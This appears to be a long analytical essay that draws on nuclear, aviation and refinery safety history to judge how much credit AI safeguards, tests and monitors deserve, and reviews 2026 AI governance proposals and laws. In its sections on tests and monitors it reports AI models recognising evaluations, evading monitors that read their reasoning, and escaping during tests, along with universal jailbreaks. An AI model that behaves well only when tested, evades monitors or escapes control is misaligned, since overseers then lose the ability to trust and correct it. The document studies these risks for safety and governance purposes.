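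Backup programs do not help either. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. Butler and Finelli point out that a century of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure. The testers might then conclude that the versions failed independently and calculate a failure rate about 300 times too low.

The limit is less severe for layers that act only on demand, because testers can create demands faster than they arise in operation. This helps little with a flight-control computer, which already takes ten or more readings a second. But if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, about 16 months of testing would be enough to show that it meets the same very demanding standard. More modest claims need less testing, and 3,000 trials can support a failure rate of one in a thousand. It is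 still difficult to make sure that the test demands resemble the real ones.

### What regulators accept instead

Aviation regulators certify software without a measured failure rate. The committee that wrote the industry's software standard found no way it could trust to estimate the probability of software errors, so it set no numerical requirement. A later standard quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* takes the same position. Regulators instead check that the developer followed good practice in specifying, writing and testing the program. Brian Perry, a senior British aviation regulator quoted in *Design for Validation*, admitted that his agency could not fully verify the Airbus A320's software, though it had certified the aircraft.

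Littlewood and Strigini thought good practice worth having but far too weak to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. If a method has produced n successful systems in a row and nothing else is known about it, the chance that the next will also succeed is:

(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

If ten out of ten systems succeed, the next one therefore has about a one in twelve chance of falling short. This estimate is probably too low, because the next system may differ from the others in a way that matters.

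Other kinds of engineering have better substitutes for testing. A designer can make a beam twice as strong as it needs to be, and a beam that holds a heavy load will hold a lighter one. Software has no comparable margin, because it fails on particular combinations of inputs rather than under excessive load. Mathematical proof can show that a program meets its written specification, but not that the specification describes the world correctly. Changing a trusted design in small steps helps, as Downer also argues, provided engineers understand how the parts affect one another.

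British nuclear regulators instead limited how reliable safety-critical software could be assumed to be. Under their guidelines, nobody could assume that it would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however well it was made. A plant that needed more protection had to get it from a separate system. This is a structuralist rule with a numerical limit. The regulators accepted that evidence can show software to be reliable only up to a point. The combined figure for the two systems still depends on their being independent.

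### Predicted and actual core damage

Nuclear power is one of the few fields where a calculation of this kind can be compared with what happened. The Reactor Safety Study estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 years of reactor operation. The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 years altogether, so the estimate implies about one meltdown. The table gives approximate rates for several ways of counting.

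| What one counts | Number | Reactor-years | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Reactors that melted in those accidents | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| The same, plus four cases of partial melting at early reactors | 9 | 20,000 | 1 in 2,200 |
| American reactors, Three Mile Island only | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |

The four early cases are Fermi 1, the Lucens reactor in Switzerland and two accidents at Saint-Laurent in France. Those who leave them out say that only a small part of the fuel melted, whereas Rasmussen's team was estimating how often most of a core would melt. Whether to count Chernobyl is disputed because the team had studied American water-cooled reactors, and the Soviet design was very different. At Fukushima, one flood destroyed three cores, so counting them separately treats related failures as independent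 evidence. Counting them once hides the fact that a site with several reactors can lose them all together.

Analysts also disagree about whether to count old accidents, since operators changed their plants after each one. Excluding them is partly justified, because a plant with better-trained operators and new procedures is less likely to repeat Three Mile Island. But if analysts exclude every accident whose cause has since been fixed, the record will always look perfect.

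The evidence suggests the estimate was too low for the world as a whole. If the true rate were one in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of three or more separate accidents by now would be about 8 per cent. The chance of at least one in American reactors alone would be about 22 per cent, so the American record neither contradicts nor confirms the study. American reactors have run for about 4,500 reactor-years since 1979 without another meltdown, which by Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives even odds of another 4,500 without one. Nearly half a century of operating a large fleet cannot establish a rate of one in 20,000, let alone the one in 100,000 that some owners now calculate.

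Before the Fukushima accident, Japanese risk calculations concentrated on faults inside the plants and largely left out tsunamis. More accurate failure rates for pumps and generators would not have corrected that omission.

### Evidence that goes out of date

AI developers have less time to gather evidence because they replace their models every few months. If repairing one fault casts doubt on a program's earlier record, replacing the whole model casts much more doubt on it. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI had to adjust which high-risk requests two new models refuse, after tests showed that the models' resistance to jailbreaks had slipped. Mowshowitz (2026) lists this among the main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the company's safety report on the models.

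If a set of safeguards has held for five generations of models, the formula for a method with a good record gives a six-in-seven chance that it will hold for the next one. That chance is acceptable when failure means a chatbot gives bad advice, but it is too low for a layer that has to prevent a catastrophe.

AI developers can measure ordinary faults faster than aircraft makers can, because a popular model handles so many requests that these faults show up within hours and can be counted. But this only works for faults that somebody notices and reports. A person who has obtained instructions for a weapon has good reason to keep quiet, so the absence of complaints is poor evidence that the filter worked.

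People who attack a safeguard learn from it, whereas the steam pressure on a relief valve does not adapt. A filter may block 999 of 1,000 recorded attacks, but the next attacker will not choose from those 1,000 at random. Once somebody finds a method that works and shares it, the filter may fail nearly every time anyone uses that method.

Testers often report how much effort it takes to defeat a safeguard. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured how long its specialists needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. The time rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, an increase of about 40 times, according to the government's December 2025 announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The institute still found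 a way to defeat the safeguards of every system it tested, and a safeguard that takes a few hours to defeat will not by itself stop a determined group.

By October 2026, AISI thought the evidence was going out of date faster than developers could renew it. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that rapid progress has outpaced several risk management practices, especially as some risks now appear during a model's development, so testing just before release comes too late for them.

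### Tests that a model recognises

Unlike a pump, a capable AI model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report that Mowshowitz discusses, covers GPT-6.2 Astra, which showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor.

A model's ability to recognise tests could greatly weaken the evidence they provide. If a developer runs 300 tests and the model behaves well in all of them, the developer can normally be 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves less than once in a hundred times. But if the model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those, only 30 of the tests are informative, and they support a claim of less than one in ten. The developer can't correct for this without knowing which 30 they were. Another 300 tests of the same kind would help less than 100 that the model could not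 distinguish from ordinary work.

Volkswagen programmed some of its diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and reduce pollution only during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the exhaust on the road. An AI model could behave similarly without anyone deliberately programming it to, since it may learn to tell tests from real use during training. Developers can check for this in a similar way, by examining records of real use or planting test cases among real tasks, and comparing the results with those from the laboratory.

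Mowshowitz concludes that, unless OpenAI changes course, we can safely assume future Astra models will always know when they are being tested. He also thinks similar scores from one model to the next are bad news, because the tests become more misleading as models improve. The first claim goes beyond the evidence, because more frequent signs of recognition do not mean that a model recognises every test, and a model can mention that a task looks artificial and still behave as it would elsewhere. But a developer who wants credit for good behaviour in tests has to show that recognition made no difference, and that is becoming harder.

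### Monitors that see less

Developers who distrust such tests can rely more on monitoring models in use, but a monitor's strength depends partly on the model it watches. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning works well if the model has to write down its plans to carry them out. If the next model can plan without writing, the same monitor becomes weaker.

AISI has tracked this in the models it tests before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026) found that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. AISI had warned of such a decline only in May. The finding agrees in part with OpenAI's own tests, in some of which GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

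Monitoring may still work despite these findings. Mowshowitz, who is pessimistic about monitors that depend on written reasoning, accepts that monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. But a monitor's failure rate measured in spring may be wrong by winter. In layer of protection analysis terms, the probability of failure on demand is rising, and a developer that keeps using the old figure will overestimate its protection.

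### Putting numbers on AI risk

Some researchers want AI developers to calculate risk anyway, as nuclear engineers did before they had much experience of accidents. Current company policies mostly set thresholds for what a model can do. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that a capability score should be an input to a risk calculation, not a substitute for its result. The danger from a model that is good at finding software flaws depends on whether somebody uses it in an attack, whether the attack succeeds and how much damage it does.

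Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose a calculation in six steps:

1. Choose a set of scenarios that represents the risk, each with a kind of attacker, a target and a method.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each stage and the damage from a successful attack.
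3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose indicators, such as test scores, that bear on how much a model would help.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change for a model with given scores.
6. Combine the estimates, with their uncertainty, into a range for the total harm.

Suppose that 50 criminal groups each attempt four attacks a year. An attack has three stages, with chances of success of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25, and a successful one costs the victim $2 million. The expected damage is:

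50 × 4 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 × $2 million = $20 million a year

If experts think a new model would raise the chance at the second stage from 0.4 to 0.8, the expected damage doubles to $40 million. If they are unsure and give a range of 0.5 to 0.9, the expected damage is between $25 million and $45 million. In the full method, every quantity has a range, and a computer draws a value from each range thousands of times to show how the total varies.

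Such a model shows where protection would help most, in this case at the second stage. It also makes a prediction that can be proved wrong. If it forecasts a tenfold rise in damage and no such rise occurs, somebody has to explain why, whereas a forecast of a "significant" rise could fit almost any outcome.

The models lack data on harm that AI has actually caused. Murray and colleagues say there is too little to check their estimates properly, although the absence of recent biological attacks puts an upper limit on the risk of such attacks. They fill the gap with expert judgement. Because few people know both AI and a field such as computer crime, they also explore using language models as estimators after comparing them with human experts. Different language models often make the same mistakes, so agreement among several of them would be weak evidence. NASA's experience before *Challenger*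 suggests that human experts can also be unreliable, at least when they judge their own organisation's work.

A deeper problem is that assessors may miss scenarios altogether. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that classical risk assessment assumes engineers can identify in advance most of the ways a system might fail. One adaptation for AI guides assessors through a systematic search for hazards and gives each risk a broad probability band instead of a precise figure, with the assumptions written down. This shows uncertainty better, but it doesn't help if the search missed the scenario that matters. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsettled how to make such models comprehensive and how to represent the links between risks, with so little history to draw on.

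Touzet and colleagues compared five fields, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all of them combine risk calculations with fixed requirements for unacceptable outcomes. They want the same for AI, but acknowledge that nobody can yet give firm guarantees about systems whose inner workings are poorly understood. They therefore call for research into AI that engineers can verify. Until that research succeeds, the fixed requirements will have to apply mainly to what surrounds the model. For example, an engineer can check that a computer has no network connection without understanding the model running on it.

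### How much credit, and for how long

Good tests can justify moderate credit for an AI layer. Suppose a developer plants 300 misdeeds among an agent's real tasks and the monitor misses three. The best estimate of the miss rate is 1 per cent, and the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 2.6 per cent. A cautious analyst who works in powers of ten would round that limit up to 10 per cent and credit the monitor with stopping nine misdeeds in ten. The planted cases have to be as hard to spot as real ones, and they should include attempts by skilled people who know how the monitor works.

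The credit given to a jailbreak filter should depend on how long it takes to break through and how quickly the company responds. If breaking through takes seven hours of attempts and the company reliably blocks the accounts responsible within one hour, the filter and the response together are a strong layer. If nobody looks at the alerts until the next day, they provide little protection against a patient attacker.

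A larger test would not be enough to support a claim of one failure in a million. A developer could easily run three million cases by computer, but they would not represent attack methods that have yet to be invented or models that behave differently in real use. It therefore makes sense to limit how low a failure rate developers can claim for AI, as Britain does for nuclear software. The lowest rate allowed should probably be higher than Britain's one in 10,000, since conventional software at least stays the same after testing.

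Credit should lapse when the developer changes the model or the monitor, gives the agent new tools or permissions, or learns of a working way round the safeguard. It also needs a time limit, because attackers improve even if nothing else changes. Nobody has established what that limit should be, but a developer can find out by repeating the same test every month. If a monitor misses 1 per cent of cases at first and its miss rate doubles every three months, the rate will pass 10 per cent after about ten months, and the monitor should then lose its credit for stopping nine cases in ten.

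Developers could record this in safety cases. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and engineers are supposed to keep them up to date from the start of development until they retire the system. An AI developer could list a failure rate, the tests behind it and an expiry date for every layer in its safety case. If the date passed without a new test, the developer would have to leave the layer out of the calculation and either show that the remaining layers were enough or stop using the model for that purpose.

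## Are the layers kept in working order, and who checks?

A test shows how well a layer works on the day of the test. Afterwards, equipment wears out, staff leave and budgets shrink, so somebody has to keep checking the layers and have the power to get them repaired.

Rasmussen thought that work drifts towards danger because layers of protection hide how close the danger is. But at BP's refinery in Texas City, auditors and staff had been warning managers about the danger for three years before the refinery exploded.

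### The tower at Texas City

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes an accident on 23 March 2005, when operators were restarting a refinery unit that made an ingredient of high-octane petrol. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower without draining any, although the written procedure required it. The explosions that followed killed 15 people and injured 180.

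The normal level in the tower was six and a half feet. By 1 p.m., twenty minutes before the explosion, the liquid had reached 158 feet, but the gauge showed less than nine feet and falling. The gauge's calibration came from data sheets that probably dated from 1975, according to a statement the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) issued with its report. One high-level alarm had sounded early that morning, but a backup alarm did not. The tower had no automatic shut-off. The control screen did not show the flows in and out together, a comparison that would have revealed that liquid was building up. Supervisors knew before the restart that the gauge was faulty, yet they signed off on equipment checks that nobody had done.

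When the liquid spilled over the top, the pressure rose and three relief valves opened as designed. They sent the liquid to a drum that was too small to hold it and had a chimney open to the air. About 7,600 gallons shot out of the chimney in under two minutes and turned to vapour, and an idling truck probably ignited it. Everyone killed was a contractor in or near temporary trailers, some of them 121 feet from the drum.

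A flare to burn off the vapour would have prevented the accident or made it much less severe, according to the board. The refinery had several chances to install one. In 1992 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cited a similar drum as unsafe but withdrew the citation as part of a settlement. The refinery's previous owner, Amoco, replaced the drum with similar equipment in 1997. BP engineers proposed a flare in 2002, but the company chose a cheaper option.

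Earlier problems with the unit had also been warnings. Since 2000, almost every restart had involved abnormally high levels in the tower, so operators were used to them. The drum had released flammable vapour eight times before, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the refinery had investigated only three of those releases.

### Budget cuts and a misleading number

In 1999 BP ordered its refineries to cut fixed spending by 25 per cent. Texas City then cut the control-room operators for the unit and its neighbours from two to one, and in 2003 gave the remaining operator a third unit to run. The central training staff fell from 28 to eight. By the day of the explosion, operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. As at Bhopal, a shortage of money had weakened several layers at once, including maintenance, training and supervision.

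BP disputed part of the board's finding. A spokesman quoted in Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast* said the company's investigation had not identified earlier budget decisions as a critical factor or an immediate cause. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because a budget cut rarely causes an explosion immediately. BP's internal documents support the board's finding. One from 2002 linked the refinery's poor condition to a decade of falling maintenance spending. The safety plan for 2005 listed as a key risk that "Texas City kills someone in the next 12-18 months". Executives had nevertheless asked refineries to cut their budgets by another 25 per cent that year.

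The warnings had so little effect partly because BP had reduced the injury rate at Texas City by 70 per cent, which led it to believe that the refinery was becoming safer. But most injuries come from slips, falls and vehicle accidents. Major explosions are so rare that the risk of one hardly affects the injury rate until it happens. The rate can therefore fall because workers are urged to hold the handrail, even while the relief system deteriorates.

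OSHA made much the same mistake by concentrating its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates. Between 1995 and 2005, about 0.2 per cent of some 2,800 high-hazard plants received a planned process-safety inspection each year, so the average plant could expect one every 500 years. Texas City's only such inspection was in 1998. Contra Costa County in California, which has its own safety law, inspected each of its plants every three years with a staff of five engineers. OSHA's fines were also too small to matter. Ten workers died at the Texas City refinery in the twenty years before the explosion, and OSHA collected $77,860 in fines over that period, while the explosion itself cost more than $1.5 billion.

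The industry has since adopted better measures. In 2010 it published a standard with four tiers of indicators, from serious leaks to near misses and overdue maintenance. The first two tiers are suitable for public reporting and the others for use inside a plant. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* reports that 25 of the Board's 26 recommendations had been closed successfully by March 2025. In the remaining one, the Board asks OSHA to make companies review the safety effects of reorganisations, staff changes and budget cuts before they go ahead. Companies already have to do this for changes to equipment.

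### The same habits in AI companies

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) compares AI development with accidents such as Chernobyl and the loss of *Challenger*, and finds similar habits in the organisations that build AI. It describes teams that are always rushed and cut safety work to make up for delays, incentives that reward new releases, safety reviewers who have no veto, and a culture of "no bad news". Meta's chief operating officer once named a conference room "Only Good News", and a former employee testified that the company ignored its own research on how Instagram affected teenage girls.

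An instructive example comes from banking. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a test showing that a rise in interest rates would endanger the bank, then changed the assumptions in its model. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen.

Benchmark scores are AI companies' equivalent of the refinery's injury rate. A model's score for refusing harmful requests is easy to publish and improve, but it doesn't measure whether anyone is watching the alerts. Kroll and colleagues object to treating such scores as proof of safety, because safety also depends on the people and procedures around a model.

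Their paper relies on selected examples, so it cannot show how common these habits are in AI companies or how often they lead to harm. Robinson's account of OpenAI, in which he blamed the speed at which people worked, fits the pattern, but it is one person's view. However, OpenAI's decision to shelve an Astra launch shows that a safety finding can outweigh the schedule.

Changes to written commitments are easier to check. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the control of superintelligence. The team broke up within a year, and Jan Leike, one of its leaders, wrote on leaving that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to products. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework so that it could adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, subject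 to conditions such as publicly announcing any adjustment.

Anthropic's original policy, also from 2023, committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026, the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) describes a statement whose organisers cite that decision.

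Companies can have good reasons to change a safety policy, since methods go out of date. There is also a serious argument that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones will take the lead. But a commitment that lapses when competition intensifies gives little protection, because that is when the company is most tempted to cut corners. The review that the Chemical Safety Board wanted for budget cuts would suit these changes too. Before weakening a commitment, the company would have to identify the protection it was losing and show what would replace it.

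Appointing internal critics helps only if they have some power. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which an official devil's advocate had little effect when colleagues regarded the dissent as a formality. Critics need independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and influence over the decision. The company also has to agree in advance that certain concerns will stop a project, so critics do not have to win the same argument each time.

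### The nuclear operators' institute

The nuclear industry brought outside critics into every plant. In September 1977, eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators also cut the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and the operators found the open valve in about 20 minutes. Engineers at the company that designed both reactors wrote memos about the danger, but no warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

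American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979 because they feared that another accident anywhere would turn the public and the government against all of them. Joseph Rees, a political scientist, named his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* after this shared vulnerability. Every company that runs an American nuclear power plant belongs to INPO.

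About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other plants spends roughly two weeks at each site. They watch operators and maintenance crews, interview staff and compare what they see with INPO's standards, which are meant to be higher than the legal minimum. Many of the inspectors run plants themselves, so they know where problems are easily missed. The team reports what needs improving, and the company has to respond. INPO also circulates lessons from incidents at one plant to the others.

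INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5, and the chief executives learn one another's grades at an annual meeting. An executive might ignore a report from a junior safety manager, but would find it harder to explain a poor grade to a room of rivals whose businesses a badly run plant endangers. Rees considered this pressure central to INPO's success.

Poor grades also cost utilities money, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the utilities own, considers the grades when setting premiums. It requires its members to belong to INPO. An accident at one plant would cost the other members money, so they have a reason to insist on high standards.

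The final source of pressure is the NRC, which, unlike INPO, can close a plant. In March 1987 the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little result. With the plant closed and losing money, INPO's president told the owner's directors that management's recovery plans were inadequate. The company's two most senior executives left in 1988. Peer pressure had not been enough until the regulator acted, but INPO then helped bring about changes beyond the control room.

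American plants improved in INPO's first decades. A typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year in 1980 and less than once a year by the 2000s. The plants went from producing about 56 per cent of their potential output to about 90 per cent.

INPO does not deserve all the credit for this improvement. The NRC tightened its rules after 1979, operators gained experience, and some of the worst plants closed. Electricity deregulation also changed owners' incentives. The economist Catherine Hausman found in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) that safety did not deteriorate when plants passed to owners selling power in competitive markets, and that some measures improved. Every American operator joined INPO, so there is no group of similar plants outside it to compare with. Automatic shutdowns are also only a partial measure of safety because, like injury rates,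 they can fall while something more dangerous gets worse.

In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel lining less than a centimetre thick held back the pressure. Neither visiting teams from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations nor inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had caught it. The owner had put off an inspection to keep the plant running, and the NRC had agreed to a delay.

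INPO also keeps its evaluations secret from the public, and in 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold INPO reports it had received voluntarily. Secrecy encourages staff to be frank, but people who live near a plant cannot see its grade and have to trust that INPO and the NRC are acting on it.

### The offshore copy

On 20 April 2010, gas and oil burst from a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico and destroyed the drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon*, killing 11 people. The cement at the bottom of the well had failed, and the crew had misread a pressure test that should have revealed this. The last barrier was the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed, which failed to seal the well, and oil flowed for 87 days. Investigators found a weak battery in one of the preventer's two control units and a faulty electrical part in the other. Managers were visiting the rig on the day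 of the blowout, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day's work.

*Deep Water* (2011), the presidential commission's report on the Deepwater Horizon spill, recommended that the oil industry create a safety institute modelled partly on the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It said the new institute should be separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's main trade association, because an organisation that lobbies against regulation cannot easily police its members. That year, API founded the Center for Offshore Safety within its own organisation.

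The centre shares lessons between companies, publishes combined data on incidents and sets standards for auditors. Its members have outside auditors check how they manage safety. But membership is voluntary, the centre does not grade companies in front of their rivals, and its findings have no strong link to insurance. A federal regulator can stop unsafe drilling and requires safety audits whether or not a company belongs to the centre.

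There is no good evidence of how much the centre has achieved. The government introduced its own rules on safety management and well design at about the same time, and blowouts on this scale are too rare to show a trend. The commission had expected the nuclear model to be difficult to copy. In 1979 most nuclear utilities were regional monopolies, so they lost little by sharing their methods. Oil companies compete for leases and guard their technology, and they worry that cooperation could break competition law.

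### The AI proposals of 2026

AI developers look more like oil companies in this respect. They sell similar products to the same customers, and a company may gain business when a rival's model fails. Akhil Bhardwaj argues in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* that AI developers are still "hostages of one another". If one company releases a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, others may feel pressure to do the same. He recommends the nuclear industry's self-regulation as a blueprint and wants companies to act before they lose their credibility in a major accident.

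AI developers most resemble nuclear utilities in their exposure to public reaction. A serious accident at one developer could bring restrictions on all of them, as utilities feared after Three Mile Island. Their incentives are less alike. Safety and profit often go together at a nuclear plant, because a plant that runs without faults also produces more electricity, whereas an AI company that holds back a model for more testing loses sales and may fall behind. Peer review would be practical among the leading American companies because there are few of them, but it would not cover foreign developers, including the Chinese companies that publish their models' weights.

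OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working on a body of their own. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), the idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July proposed an organisation that would test the most powerful systems before release. Industry would provide most of the money to pay for skilled staff and enough computing power. The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees American brokers. Brokers who deal with the public must belong to that authority, it can fine or expel them, and a government agency supervises it. An AI body without those powers would resemble the Center for Offshore Safety more than the brokers' regulator.

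On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives its name as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

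1. Controls inside the company monitor what models can do and how they behave, including whether they break into other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

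The fourth layer would have helped BP, where no board member was responsible for checking how well the company prevented major accidents. The others would have helped less, because BP's internal audits and outside studies had already found the problems. Its managers did not fix them, and nobody outside the company made them. The accord creates no new legal requirements, and Trump said AI companies should police themselves.

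In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord a positive step in many ways, but one that leaves other questions unanswered. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight to back it. INPO's history supports the Atlantic Council's view, since even an industry with strong peer pressure needed the NRC to deal with Peach Bottom.

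Insurance could supply some of the missing pressure to keep safety layers in working order. Dattani and two co-authors (2026) propose in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* that frontier developers form a mutual insurer, which would enforce standards, have members review one another's incidents and pay for shared safety research. They think lawsuits are a poor substitute because courts are slow and most cases end in a settlement instead of an expert investigation.

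Nuclear operators already share risk in this way. If an accident's costs exceed the plant's own liability insurance, a federal law can require every reactor owner to pay up to about $160 million per reactor. With some 95 reactors, the pool is about $15 billion. An AI insurer would find it harder to set fair premiums, because it would have few past losses to base them on and the models would keep changing. It also could not compensate anyone for a catastrophe that destroyed the insurer or its customers. And unless the law required insurance, a company that disliked the insurer's standards could leave.

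Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for legislation requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the laboratories. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The evaluators would resemble the NRC's resident inspectors. Almost every American nuclear plant has at least two, who can walk into the control room unannounced and read the maintenance records. Evaluators inside an AI company could see whether staff respond to a monitor's alarm at night, which a test before release cannot show. They could also watch models that the company uses only internally. Living close to the people they inspect can make inspectors too sympathetic, so the NRC normally moves them to another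 plant within seven years.

The table compares these arrangements with the two older ones.

| Arrangement | Who checks | Pressure to fix what they find | Who can order a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Staff and peers from other plants | Grades shown to other chief executives, insurance premiums | NRC |
| Center for Offshore Safety | Outside auditors | Weak within the centre | Federal offshore regulator |
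| Joint Commitment | Internal team, outside auditor, board committee | A moral obligation | The company itself |
| Planned AI standards body | Its own testers | Not settled | Not settled |
| Proposed mutual insurer | The insurer and other members | Members' shared money | Nobody, though it could refuse cover |
| Amodei's proposed law | Outside testers and evaluators inside laboratories | Legal duties | Government |

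### Who writes the rules

Much of the opposition concerns the companies' motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely. But he points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Tom Wheeler, former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, wants to ensure that laboratories make decisions in the public interest.

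Smaller rivals worry about being shut out. The Straits Times reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to those companies writing them. Rules that require a large testing department cost a small company proportionately more. A standards body could reduce this problem by applying its strictest rules only to the most capable models and by giving smaller developers, customers and independent researchers seats on its board.

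Amodei's legislation faces a similar suspicion even though the government would enforce it. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), Trump adviser David Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, as utilities had in INPO. That is a good reason to examine the details of the plan, but it does not show that inspectors would be useless.

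Those who prefer industry bodies to government regulators can point to Texas City, where OSHA hardly used its legal powers and had too few inspectors who understood refineries. AI expertise is even more concentrated in the companies, whose salaries governments struggle to match. The nuclear arrangement deals with this by combining peers who understand the work with a regulator that can stop it.

Outside checking also has to be technically possible. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that constraints on developing and releasing frontier AI can be verified, reported and independently audited. Their claim is most plausible for matters outside the model, such as who can access its weights, how quickly staff respond to alarms and whether a test network is closed.

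### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and protects employees who report dangers. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law does not require independent audits.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). A first violation can cost up to $1 million, a small sum for such a company.

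Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the same time but goes further on auditing. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. If a developer launched models as often as OpenAI did while Robinson worked there, each audit would cover three or four models, and an auditor who looked only at the newest would miss most of them. None of the three states has created anything like the NRC's resident inspectors.

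The European Union's AI Act gives a regulator more direct powers. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess serious risks, test their models and report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code that many of them have signed sets deadlines of between two and 15 days, depending on the harm. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these developers since 2 August 2026. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026) describes the Commission's powers to evaluate models itself and keep them off the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

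These laws are weakest on near misses and on models still being tested. In California, a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, although a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count. The 2026 break-ins by Anthropic's models injured nobody and did not involve such deception, so a developer might not have had to report them. Aviation's confidential reporting system is meant to collect such events. Anthropic's models got out during tests. In Europe, some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research puts such tests beyond the Commission's reach, as The Next Web reported in October 2026. If they are right, the Commission can inspect a model only once it is on sale.
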